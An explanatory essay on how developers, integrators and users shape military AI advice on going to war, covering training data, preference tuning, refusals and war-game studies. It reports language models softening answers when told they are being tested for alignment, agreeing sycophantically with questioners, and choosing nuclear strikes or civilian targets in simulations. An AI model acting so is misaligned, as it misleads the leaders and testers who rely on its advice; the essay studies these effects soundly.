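# Developers, integrators and users of military decision-support AI in decisions to resort to force

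## Resort-to-force decisions and the three groups behind AI advice

Military decision-support AI is software that analyses information or suggests options for people making military decisions. Armed forces have used computers this way for decades, mostly for narrow calculations. Newer systems find patterns in satellite images and intercepted messages, forecast what an adversary will do next, and rank possible responses. Some include large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and write answers to requests. Some of this output can reach leaders deciding whether to go to war. The developers who build the software, the integrators who fit it into a government's routines, and the users who read its results often know little about one another's work.

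Suppose a neighbouring army starts moving towards the border. A language model condenses several hundred intelligence reports into one paragraph, which describes the movements as "consistent with preparations for an attack". A staff officer pastes the paragraph into the morning briefing for the head of government, who reads it and has to decide whether to strike first. The head of government makes the decision, but the model's wording frames it. The model's engineers had never heard of this border, the officer cannot explain why the model produced that phrase, and the head of government may not know that a model was involved.

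### The decision to fight and the conduct of war

The resort to force is the decision whether and when a state begins to use armed force. The conduct of war is how the state then fights, including its choice of targets, weapons and tempo. Philosophers call the justice of going to war *jus ad bellum* and justice in the fighting *jus in bello*. Erskine and Miller (2026) explain in *Computer says, "war"* that the United Nations Charter, which bans force with stated exceptions, governs the decision to start, while international humanitarian law governs the fighting. The leader in the border example would have to rely on the exception for self-defence. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) point out in *Integrators at war* that the Charter affirms this right but does not settle whether it covers a strike against an attack that has not yet happened.

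Most research and diplomacy on military AI concerns its use in combat. Findings about targeting can inform decisions to resort to force, but only by analogy, and the analogy needs checking each time.

A decision-support system also differs from an autonomous weapon in that it leaves the decision with a person. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) uses the term "autonomous weapon" for a system that, once someone has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Either kind of system can play a part in starting a war or in fighting one. The border briefing is decision support before any war has begun. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of decision support during war, Israel's Lavender, a database that ranks people by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat. It also describes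 a South Korean anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, which can lock on to a fixed target by itself in an emergency. An autonomous system might even start a war, which Erskine and Miller call automated self-defence. Their examples are underwater drones whose encounters escalate and automated responses to a cyber attack.

Nadibaidze and colleagues keep the word "support" because it is the common term, but they warn that it presumes a benefit, when in many cases such systems seem to weaken the human role. The boundary between support and automation is also not fixed. Erskine and Miller note that once a system's recommendations feed into command-and-control networks, the technical conditions exist for advice to turn into automatic action.

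### Who takes part, and where AI can enter

Civilian leaders usually decide whether to go to war, but military officers, intelligence analysts, legal advisers and institutions of democratic control also take part in the process. The United States alone has 18 intelligence organisations with a combined annual budget above $100 billion, and many of them protect their independence. Erskine and Miller think such organisations will probably each adopt their own AI systems. A president could then receive competing AI assessments, or a combined assessment that hides the disagreement.

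AI can enter this process well before the leader sees anything. Müller and colleagues sort the possible tasks by the people who would otherwise do them. The simplest is data analysis, such as detecting enemy vehicles in an image, which junior staff normally do. AI can also look for patterns in an enemy's movements or communications, which is normally a job for trained analysts. Senior analysts draw on a broad range of information to forecast what may happen and to recommend courses of action, the military options from which a commander or leader can choose. A system that takes over this work comes close to the decision itself. The simpler tasks matter too, because a forecast based on miscounted vehicles is wrong even if the forecasting works well.

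The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* raises a similar concern about nuclear weapons. Diplomacy has focused on keeping humans in charge of nuclear decisions, but AI is also spreading through conventional sensors and intelligence systems outside nuclear command. AI in these systems may give leaders false confidence in their understanding of events.

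Older decision-support systems played a much smaller part. According to Wood and colleagues, they date from the 1970s and relied on intricate decision trees, with rules that specialists wrote by hand. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the typical example of calculating an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, where the same input always yields the same output. Machine learning replaced many hand-written rules with patterns drawn from data. Language models then made it possible for software to draft reports and briefings, turning analysis into the text that a leader reads.

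These models are also easy to obtain. In 2025 the Pentagon announced that it was putting a government version of Google's Gemini on its internal platform, GenAI.mil.

### Developers, integrators and users

Müller and colleagues divide the people around such a system into three groups according to what they do.

| Group | Function | Typical jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Build and train the AI model or system | Software engineers, data scientists, machine learning engineers, software architects |
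| Integrators | Fit the system into existing data, procedures and chains of command | Project managers, human factors experts, systems engineers, lawyers |
| Users | Read or act on the output | Political leaders, military leaders, legal, intelligence and policy advisers |

Developers tend to have technical training and little experience of politics or military affairs. Users mostly come from the humanities, social sciences or law, and senior officers seldom understand the deeper technical details. Integrators have to understand both sides well enough to connect them. They also attract the least notice, because hardly anyone sees their work when they do it well. Müller and colleagues observe that the published summary of NATO's AI strategy refers throughout to developing and using AI, but mentions integration only in connection with making systems work together.

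The European Union's AI Act, a law for civilian AI, uses different categories. It deals mainly with providers, roughly the organisations that put a system on the market, and deployers, the organisations that use it. Müller and colleagues object that this treats an operator of AI as a single institution, and they chose their own terms to bring out the people involved. If a defence ministry bought a language model, the Act's categories would treat the whole ministry as one deployer, while theirs would distinguish an integration team who may know that the model handles a regional dialect badly from a minister who has never heard of the problem.

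Müller and colleagues describe the three groups, the organisation, the task and the software together as a socio-technical system, a term that treats people and technology as one working whole. Research on such systems began with Eric Trist's studies of British coal mining in the 1950s. It showed that improving the technology alone can make the whole perform worse, because the change creates dependencies that nobody designed. Müller and colleagues suspect, but have not measured, that armed forces are now in this position, with powerful software and comparatively poorly trained people around it.

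Those who proposed the division acknowledge some overlap between the groups. Lawyers, privacy experts and interface designers work among both developers and integrators, and one person can belong to two groups or even all three. The proposers expect such people to be rare, because combining the roles takes long experience.

In practice, the three groups may overlap. Under some contracts, a company's engineers work inside a military command, where they adjust the software alongside the officers who rely on it. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve, among them the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defence contracts. A developer may also fine-tune a model before the sale, training it further on a smaller and more specialised set of examples, and an integrator may fine-tune it again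 afterwards with classified material. Either round of training could change how often the model declines a request, which the field calls a refusal.

"Users" is the loosest category. It includes both the analyst who types a question into a chatbot and the president who reads one sentence derived from the answer. Only the analyst can ask a follow-up question. An analyst who starts using a public chatbot without telling anyone is also acting as an integrator, but without the training. Müller and colleagues consider this direct adoption likely because off-the-shelf models are cheap, run on ordinary hardware and let people bypass the usual technical oversight.

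### Why the advice is hard to train and to check

Armies constantly rehearse fighting wars and generate a great deal of data about it, but there is far less data about the decision to start one. Müller and colleagues give three reasons: a war involves many decisions to use force but only one decision to start, so a model has few past cases to learn from; each case typically involves a new enemy; and old cases may not fit new circumstances. The usual remedy for scarce data is to build human knowledge directly into the model, but they doubt this would work because nobody understands the reasoning behind such decisions well enough to express it mathematically.

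The claim about new enemies has exceptions. The United States, for example, attacked Iran in June 2025 and again in February 2026. But a single precedent offers little to learn from, and the first attack had changed Iran.

The scarcity of past crises hampers testing as much as training. If testers can find only ten crises, a model that errs 26% of the time would still forecast all ten correctly about once in twenty tries (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), assuming the crises are independent and alike. A vehicle detector would have to err only about 0.3% of the time to have the same chance of a perfect record over 1,000 images. Crises are neither independent nor alike, so the true uncertainty about the forecaster is larger than this calculation suggests.

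It is also hard to know what counts as an error. Müller and colleagues compare AI advice with cryptography, the use of codes to protect messages. People who encrypt a message know they want secrecy, and they can recognise failure when the enemy reads the message and acts on it. People who ask an AI system about going to war often cannot specify what they want beyond good advice, and no one can observe what would have happened had they chosen otherwise.

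Suppose the model in the border example warns of an attack. If the leader waits, events will give some indication of whether the warning was right, though an imperfect one, since a visible alert or a private threat may cause the neighbour to call the attack off. If the leader strikes first, the neighbour's troops will probably fight back whether or not they had meant to invade, and no observer can reliably tell whether the strike forestalled a war or caused one. Developers therefore learn least from the warnings that leaders act on. A model could predict attacks far too often, and a government that trusted it would have trouble finding out.

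This difficulty applies to only some of what a system might produce before a war. People can check whether a photograph shows tanks or whether a state possesses a certain weapon, though the answer can come too late. Judgements about intentions, or about the consequences of acting and not acting, are hard to check, and a leader contemplating a first strike needs those judgements.

### Four complications and a dispute over the word "AI"

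In June 2024, Erskine and Miller's *AI and the Decision to Go to War* surveyed four "complications" that they expect when AI informs decisions to resort to force. They develop these in a later article.

The displacement of human judgement comes first on their list. Deterrence depends on states reading one another correctly, and they assume that the decisions on the other side are made by people who feel fear, hold back, and send signals to calm a crisis. If software does part of the deciding, states can misread each other. Ashley Deeks, a contributor to their 2026 collection, imagines an autonomous underwater vehicle that cannot recognise a warning shot. Decision support carries a milder version of the risk, especially when leaders accept recommendations without question or have little time to examine them.

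Working with these systems can also affect people's judgment. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, and people who defer habitually may also lose the skill to judge for themselves. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is known to be more reliable than the alternative. Vold, another contributor, argues, however, that software could improve commanders' reasoning by narrowing the options to the ones that matter and compensating for fatigue and emotion.

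Opacity raises a political problem because citizens and other governments expect a state that goes to war to justify itself. A state that relied on AI output it cannot explain will struggle to do so, or to say who was responsible if the war proves unlawful. The remaining complication is organisational, as AI can strengthen or distort a government's chain of command and its habits of deliberation. Erskine and Miller place the work on integrators in this category.

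Wood and colleagues would find much of this too general. They surveyed military uses of AI, from maintenance scheduling to drone swarms, and concluded that criticism of one type of system does not always apply to another. Clearview AI's facial recognition raises questions about false matches and bias based on appearance. Primer's software, which processes and summarises intercepted Russian speech, raises hardly any of these questions, but it might flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. They want researchers to avoid the term "AI" as far as possible and instead name the system and its use.

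The objection is valid against anyone who applies a finding about Lavender to a language model that summarises troop movements, because the data, the errors and the people reading the output all differ. But the resort to force upsets the ranking that Wood and colleagues propose. They regard software that nominates targets as more fraught than software that processes intelligence, because nominating targets lets people offload a decision about who may die, while processing intelligence need not replace human judgement on the gravest matters. Before a war, however, a processed summary may be the leader's main source of information. Their reasoning allows for this, since they grant that both kinds of software can make identical mistakes and that the difference in seriousness comes from the significance of the output.

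### What is publicly known about actual decisions

In 2024 Erskine and Miller described the effect of AI on decisions to start wars as limited and indirect. Two years later they still saw that effect mainly in the collection and analysis of intelligence. They consider a more direct role "imminent and inevitable", partly because of the spread of AI through other kinds of decision and the pressure to match rivals, but they also call this claim speculative. The closest they come to citing direct evidence is reports that the consultancy Rhombus Power, and contractors working with US special forces, tested systems meant to predict an adversary's attacks.

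Secrecy explains some of the gap. Governments deliberate about war in private, and the design of many systems is classified, so Wood and colleagues had to rely on "educated guesswork" for parts of their survey. Nadibaidze and colleagues found it hard, without privileged access, to establish what part a system played in a particular use of force, even though they were studying targeting, which journalists have covered far more than decisions to resort to force.

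The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 illustrates the imbalance. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System, a Palantir-built platform that US forces use to combine intelligence, planning and targeting data. After a month the total was 13,000. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that such systems serve to generate as many targets as possible and do not address whether more strikes bring strategic success. These accounts concern the speed and scale of a war that President Trump had already ordered. It is not publicly known whether any AI output informed his order.

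An episode from that spring comes closer to the resort to force. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military and claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to intercept the ship. They called the operation off after officials determined that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the material on board, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One of CNN's four sources said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

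The sources are anonymous, and the United States was already at war in the region. But it was not at war with China, so the planned boarding, unlike a targeting error, raised the question of using force against a new opponent. Much as in the border example, information passed from a chatbot to an analyst and then into a report on which others prepared to act. The mistake was about a ship's cargo, which has a definite answer, and officials found it in time. A mistake about Beijing's intentions would have been much harder to catch.

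## How training choices shape what a model says about using force

In the border example, a language model described troop movements as "consistent with preparations for an attack". That wording partly reflects choices its developers made. They selected its training text, adjusted its answers to suit human raters, trained it to decline certain requests, influenced how it expresses doubt, and tested it before release. Each of these choices can change what the model says about war, even though most had nothing to do with war.

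### Training data

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a large collection of documents, so its picture of how states behave in a crisis comes from what people have written about crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers and found that they treated tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons as an ordinary means of pressure. Payne suggests this may be because a large Cold War literature discusses such weapons as usable, or because models lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Outsiders cannot settle the question because developers do not disclose their training data.

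Researchers can still measure how different facts affect a finished model's answers. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, did this with a conjoint experiment, which varies several facts in an otherwise fixed text to separate the effect of each. GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model, played a leader deciding whether to intervene militarily and answered on a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely invade). The five scenarios resembled recent or feared wars, including an invasion over suspected weapons of mass destruction and an assault on a self-governing island. Seven facts each had two possible values, giving 128 combinations per scenario and 640 in all. Chupilkin ran each combination 100 times.

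The average score was 34.9. High domestic support raised it by 25.6 points and a high chance of victory by 22.9. The costs had smaller effects. International condemnation lowered the score by 8.9 points, deaths among the invading troops by 7.6, economic damage by 6.5 and civilian deaths by 5.7. Chupilkin says costs had about half the effect of support and likely victory. That is roughly right for the four costs added together (28.8 points against 48.4), but each cost alone had only a fifth to two fifths of the effect of either advantage.

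A minister who received such a score would not see the weights behind it. Integrators could recover them by running the same kind of experiment on the model they plan to install, but would still not know whether the weights came from the training text, later fine-tuning or the wording of the question.

Models also recommend different actions depending on which country they are advising. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put different states into 151 expert-written scenarios and asked eight models to recommend an action to each state. In the scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference may reflect the training text, but it may also be sound strategy, since states have different nuclear doctrines. In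 a sample the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues therefore decline to call the differences bias. An integrator can easily find such differences by swapping country names in a test question, but would need a regional specialist to judge whether they make sense.

Old data may also be a poor match for a new setting. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn commanders that a model trained to spot flooded buildings in Houston may do poorly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. They discuss the conduct of war, but the problem is worse before a war. An analyst can look at the photograph and see that the model was wrong, but there is no such visible sign when past crises don't match the present one. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*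 (2026) offers some evidence on which questions this affects most. The study gave models only what was known at each moment in the early stages of that year's Middle East conflict, and found them more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on politically ambiguous ones with many actors.

### Fine-tuning on human preferences

After the initial training, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. This makes models much more polite and useful, but the raters judge how an answer reads to them and cannot know whether following it would keep a country out of a needless war.

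Payne suspects that this training can produce restraint. If raters dislike aggressive answers, a model may learn to avoid escalation even where the situation seems to call for it. The evidence comes from 21 simulated crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played each other and copies of themselves. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

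Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models and rarely used tactical nuclear weapons. With a deadline, it used them in all eight games and won six. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the game's accident rule escalated a less severe choice. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war deliberately.

Payne thinks preference training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat was enough to overcome. This is a hypothesis, because OpenAI has not published its training details. The deadlines also belonged to particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of other details in those scenarios. Still, a leader considering a first strike often believes that time is short. An integrator who tested the model on calm, open-ended questions would see its restraint and could easily miss how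 its behavior changes under a deadline.

### Agreement with the person asking

Raters also tend to prefer answers that share their views, which teaches models to agree with users, a habit researchers call sycophancy. *PARROT* (2025), which introduces a test for sycophancy, summarises earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found it in several major assistants and linked it to the reward model giving higher scores to answers that matched the user's beliefs.

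Training can turn raters' mild preference into a model's strong habit. Suppose raters compare two equally good briefings and prefer the one that supports the questioner's view 60% of the time. A standard reward model will score that briefing higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In theory, training then multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by e^(0.41/β), where β is a setting that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. With β at 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold, so a model that supported the questioner's view half the time before training would do so 98% of the time afterwards. Real training usually stops short of this limit and also rewards many other qualities, including accuracy.

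A model can agree with its user in ways that don't look like flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists several, including leaving out an unwelcome caveat, matching the user's apparent certainty and dropping a correct position when the user pushes back. According to *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), models that search documents also tend to bring up material that fits the view already present in the question. *Institutional AI* (2026) warns that a model may also overstate its confidence in the view it attributes to the user, and that this does added harm in settings such as decision support.

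In the border example, the model would be agreeing with the staff officer, who typed the question, and not with the head of government. An officer who fears an attack might ask which reports point to one. The model finds those reports and leaves out the ones that suggest a routine exercise. The head of government then reads the officer's suspicion as if it were an independent finding. An integrator could catch this by asking once for signs of an attack and once for signs of an exercise, then comparing the answers, but the head of government sees only the paragraph and can't make that comparison.

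*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports evidence on the other side. In its experiment, people who consulted a measurably sycophantic model made choices that were closer together on average, and more accurate where a right answer existed. They also became more confident. The paper does not rule out harm in every setting, and advice on war seems a likely exception, because judgements about an adversary's intentions are so hard to check that leaders might become more confident without becoming more accurate.

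### Refusals

Developers train models to decline some requests, such as help with building a weapon. A refusal is easy for the user to notice, but the briefing they write may not mention it. The omission can then bias the advice toward or against force, depending on what is missing. If a model will not draft strike options, diplomacy takes up more of the briefing. If it will describe a strike's military value but not estimate how many civilians would die, the reader loses a reason to hold back.

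Models rarely refused to answer in the largest recent experiment. Jensen and colleagues asked each model 9,514 questions five times, and many of the questions included nuclear use as an option. GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, had the most refusals and failed answers combined, but it refused only five times.

A developer's restrictions can also show up as a low score. Chupilkin repeated one scenario, a war over spheres of influence, on several models. GPT-4o averaged 2.1 out of 100, while the smaller GPT-4o mini averaged 32.7. Chupilkin thinks the difference probably reflects stricter limits set by the developer as well as GPT-4o's greater sophistication. The facts of the case barely changed GPT-4o's score. A high chance of victory added 1.6 points, compared with 24.9 for the smaller model. A reader might take GPT-4o's low score as a judgement on this particular war, when the model would have given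 a similar score to any war.

Testers often give a model an unlawful order to see whether it refuses. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, argues that this test may miss a lot, because real conflicts also present unlawful or doubtful acts as ordinary options. Drinkall had GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 each run 30 simulated air conflicts. In each simulation, one model controlled all six fictional nations, and each nation chose up to three actions per turn for 14 turns. Nobody ordered the models to attack civilians, but the list of targets included hospitals, refugee camps and residential areas. LLaMA-3.1 struck at least one civilian target in about two thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini-2.5 in a sixth.

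Such strikes were still a small share of the models' actions. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.5 per simulation, out of as many as 252 actions. Because the experiment concerns targeting, its strike rates do not apply to the decision to fight. The point about refusals does apply, because a model may decline a blunt request to justify an illegal invasion but still rank the same invasion second on a list of five options.

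Military buyers have reason to want fewer refusals, and further fine-tuning can remove them. Drinkall thinks a model's underlying leanings could plausibly survive such retraining, though the study tested only public versions. If they do, an integrator who removed the refusals would still have a model with those leanings, but without the most visible warning.

### How a model expresses doubt

A language model calculates probabilities for the next word and usually picks one of the likely words partly at random, so the same question can produce different advice. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of those questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use on some runs and something milder on others.

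| Model | Escalation questions with the same answer all five times | Questions with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

A leader who reads one briefing sees only one of these answers, and the briefing does not show that another run might have given a different one. Integrators could partly fix this by running each question several times and reporting how much the answers vary. But a consistent model is not necessarily safe. Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of cases.

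*The Prompt War* reports that GPT-4o mini's scores varied most from run to run when victory was likely and the public was supportive. These conditions also pushed its scores towards war, so its advice was least stable when it was most likely to matter.

The words a model uses to express doubt are a separate problem. "Consistent with preparations for an attack" means only that the evidence does not rule out an attack, and the same evidence may fit an exercise equally well. A caveat also does not always affect the recommendation it accompanies. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn.

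Developers could train models to give probabilities instead of phrases. Users would then want to check whether events rated at 70% happen about 70% of the time, but there are too few comparable crises to do so. Even unlimited data would leave some uncertainty about what will happen next. Probasco and colleagues compare this to a coin toss, where repeated tosses can show that a coin is fair but not how it will land next. A model's confident prediction of an adversary's next move may obscure uncertainty that nobody could remove.

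### Testing before release

The tests a developer runs to find these problems can change the behaviour they measure. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a full-scale war. The question included five facts, each set to high or low, which made 32 versions. Each model answered every version ten times, then ten more times with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values."

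The sentence cut average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3 out of 100. Willingness fell in all 20 models, and in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview it fell from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success was the most influential fact for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims became the most influential for 12 when it was included. This was mostly because success and domestic support had less influence on the scores. Chupilkin found no clear overall increase in the relative weight the models gave to civilian deaths.

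None of this shows that the models were being deceptive, and few real tests are labelled so bluntly. But a developer could honestly report a low average that the model would not reproduce in a ministry. An integrator cannot detect this from the report alone, but has a better chance after repeating the questions in the format that staff will use, with no mention of a test. Even that result may not last, because companies can change an online model without notice.

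A model's answers can also change with the time limit, the length of the simulation and the language. Payne's results are a reason to test with and without deadlines. In Drinkall's simulations, the expected civilian harm per strike on civilian or shared infrastructure rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a short test would have shown less harm per strike than a long one. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Covering two languages, two time limits, nine nuclear-armed states and three ways of framing the threat takes 108 versions of a single question, or 540 answers if testers repeat each five times.

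*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that no method yet exists to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Armed forces have long tolerated a similar gap in other models, which commanders used as aids to thinking. Probasco and colleagues point to research showing that few models of military operations, apart from those based on physics, were ever adequately validated.

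### What simulated crises can show

In the best-known early experiment of this kind, in 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models run fictional nations during invasions and cyber attacks. All five escalated at first. Peaceful actions remained more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally took sudden violent or even nuclear action. Xu and colleagues reported similar results for 12 newer models in 2025. The 2026 experiments use even newer models, many more repetitions and better controls.

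Sceptics can fairly argue that the experimental set-up produces much of the models' behaviour. Half of the 30 actions available in Drinkall's study were military strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. In Payne's game, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to how much more escalatory its action was than the other side's. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, but under those rules a concession would usually have lost territory.

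A fixed menu of answers can also leave out options that models would choose. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. All 14 proposed conditional cooperation, which the original menu had not offered. For most of the alternatives proposed across all topics, at least one of the two expert reviewers could match the proposal to the option the model had usually chosen before. The original menu had therefore simplified the models' answers more than it distorted them.

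GPT-5.2 was tested in two of the experiments, and its results show how much the format matters. In Payne's study, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, every model, including GPT-5.2, chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers on escalation. The two figures measure different things, since a game of up to 40 turns offers many more chances to use a weapon than a single question does. But someone who read only one study would get a very different impression of the model from someone who read only the other.

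The role a model is given may also affect its answers. Payne, Drinkall and Chupilkin had models act as leaders or nations, whereas a decision-support system advises someone else. A model told to be a cunning premier with a taste for risk, as one side in Payne's game was, may simply be playing the part well. Jensen and colleagues come closer to real use by asking for a recommendation, although a single multiple-choice question is still very different from a briefing. None of these experiments tests the same model in both roles in the same crisis, which would show how much the role matters. Neither the models nor human players in a war game face real consequences. There is also little evidence for comparing models with people. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, though they cite a simulated conflict between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than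 national-security experts.

The experiments are more convincing as comparisons between models. When every model receives the same scenario, menu of options and role, these cannot explain why the models differ. Jensen and colleagues compared eight models in pairs and found significant differences on escalation in 27 of the 28 pairs. ERNIE chose nuclear threats or use in 8% of its answers, and GLM did so in 23%. A ministry that picks one model over another is therefore also picking a default leaning on escalation, possibly without knowing it.

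That leaning holds only for the kind of question tested. On whether a state should acquire nuclear weapons, nearly all the answers were against, and no two of the eight models differed significantly. Gemini was the model that most often recommended no escalation, yet it turned down arms-control agreements 69% of the time. One test is therefore not enough to label a model hawkish or dovish. Jensen and colleagues recommend separate tests for any system that adds its own instructions, documents and tools to a model, because these may change the model's behaviour again.

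### Why early choices are hard to undo

In *Educating AI developers to prevent harmful path dependency* (2024), Chiodo, Müller and Sienknecht argue that minor flaws can grow into harmful machine-made decisions if developers do not reflect on the ethics of what they are building. Path dependency means that each choice makes some later choices easier and others harder. The same three researchers later wrote the article that distinguishes between developers, integrators and users.

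Suppose a developer tells raters that a helpful answer gives a clear recommendation. Raters then mark down answers that say the evidence cannot settle the question. Training on these ratings leads the reward model, and then the language model, to favour decisive answers. Testers compare each new version with the last, so decisive answers become the standard. An integrator designs a briefing form with one box for the model's assessment, and staff get used to finding a firm sentence there. Nobody has done anything obviously wrong, but changing course now requires new ratings, new training, new tests, a new form and retrained staff, when at the start it would have required only rewriting a line of instructions.

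Some changes to a model's behaviour are easy to make. A few days of fine-tuning can alter its manner considerably, and in Chupilkin's later experiment one added sentence lowered models' willingness to start a war by 13 points. But that sentence also changed which facts affected the models' answers, which the average alone would not have shown. The path-dependency argument is therefore strongest for the weights a model gives to different considerations and for the procedures that develop around it, and weaker for tone, which a developer can adjust easily at almost any stage.

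Chiodo and colleagues think many developers have "only a rudimentary ethical understanding" of their AI. Developers may also lack the political knowledge to see that a firm recommendation can limit a leader's options, or the legal knowledge to distinguish an attack under way from an expected one. Above all, they often do not know how people will use the model. Probasco and colleagues describe early products sold as an all-purpose "battle buddy", able to identify enemy units, analyse intelligence and propose courses of action. A developer cannot properly test such a product for a use that nobody has specified. Müller and colleagues make it part of the integrator's job to ensure that developers have this information.

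Chiodo and colleagues propose education as the remedy, built around ten "pillars" of responsible development, each with detailed questions for developers to ask themselves at every stage of a system's life. They say this is the only way to avoid harmful path dependencies, which seems too strong. Training could well teach an engineer to ask who will read the model's answers, but the engineer still will not find out if that information is classified or if the model was finished before the defence ministry became a customer.

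## What developers want from military contracts, and what they can control

Developers often do not know how an armed force will use their models, but the customer can tell them. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which made some provision for telling them. Most of the terms stayed secret until September 2026, when The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted. The news site had sued the government to get them.

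### The 2025 contracts and their amendments

The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making. The Intercept reported nothing specific about decisions to start a war, but the quoted wording is broad enough to cover advice on such decisions.

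The Pentagon could give the companies test data for its own uses of AI, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting the technology. The companies would report how well their models performed and what future models might do, and would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI. Staff from all four companies would join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations.

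With such a briefing, the engineers in the border example could have learned that analysts would use their model to condense reports for a head of government. They could then have tested how readers interpret "consistent with preparations for an attack". But the contracts allowed this kind of sharing without requiring it, and outsiders do not know how much the companies learned.

The companies also had to give the Pentagon forecasts of the risks that their future models might bring, so that it could avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest. Khlaaf thinks the forecasts published so far offer little evidence and favour risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. The Pentagon has good reason to ask the companies, since they know the models best.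 But they have little reason to volunteer that nobody can properly validate their models' advice on starting a war, so the Pentagon also needs a second opinion from someone who isn't selling anything.

Later amendments added more products, whose descriptions the government redacted. One amendment, dated 27 February 2026, provided for OpenAI engineers to help government staff install and use the company's system. The engineers could work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare. These commands prepare many of the military options that a president considers, though they do not decide whether to go to war. The engineers do part of an integrator's job and may notice problems that colleagues at head office cannot see, but secrecy rules may stop them from passing on the details.

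The same amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The Intercept found no such section in the documents for Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for their contracts covering classified networks, so the comparison means little.

### Why companies want the work

The 2025 contracts were worth little to companies of this size. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it had raised $110 billion from investors, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). That is 550 times the most it could earn from its original Pentagon contract. But the Pentagon spends nearly a trillion dollars a year, and a company with a successful prototype is well placed to win larger orders. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to go public, which probably made them more eager to keep a prestigious customer.

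The contracts also offered companies influence. A company that comments on the Pentagon's AI strategy can recommend the kind of system it sells. The recommendation may be sincere, since engineers tend to believe in what they build, but officials who write a strategy with suppliers' help may not give much thought to leaving AI out of a decision.

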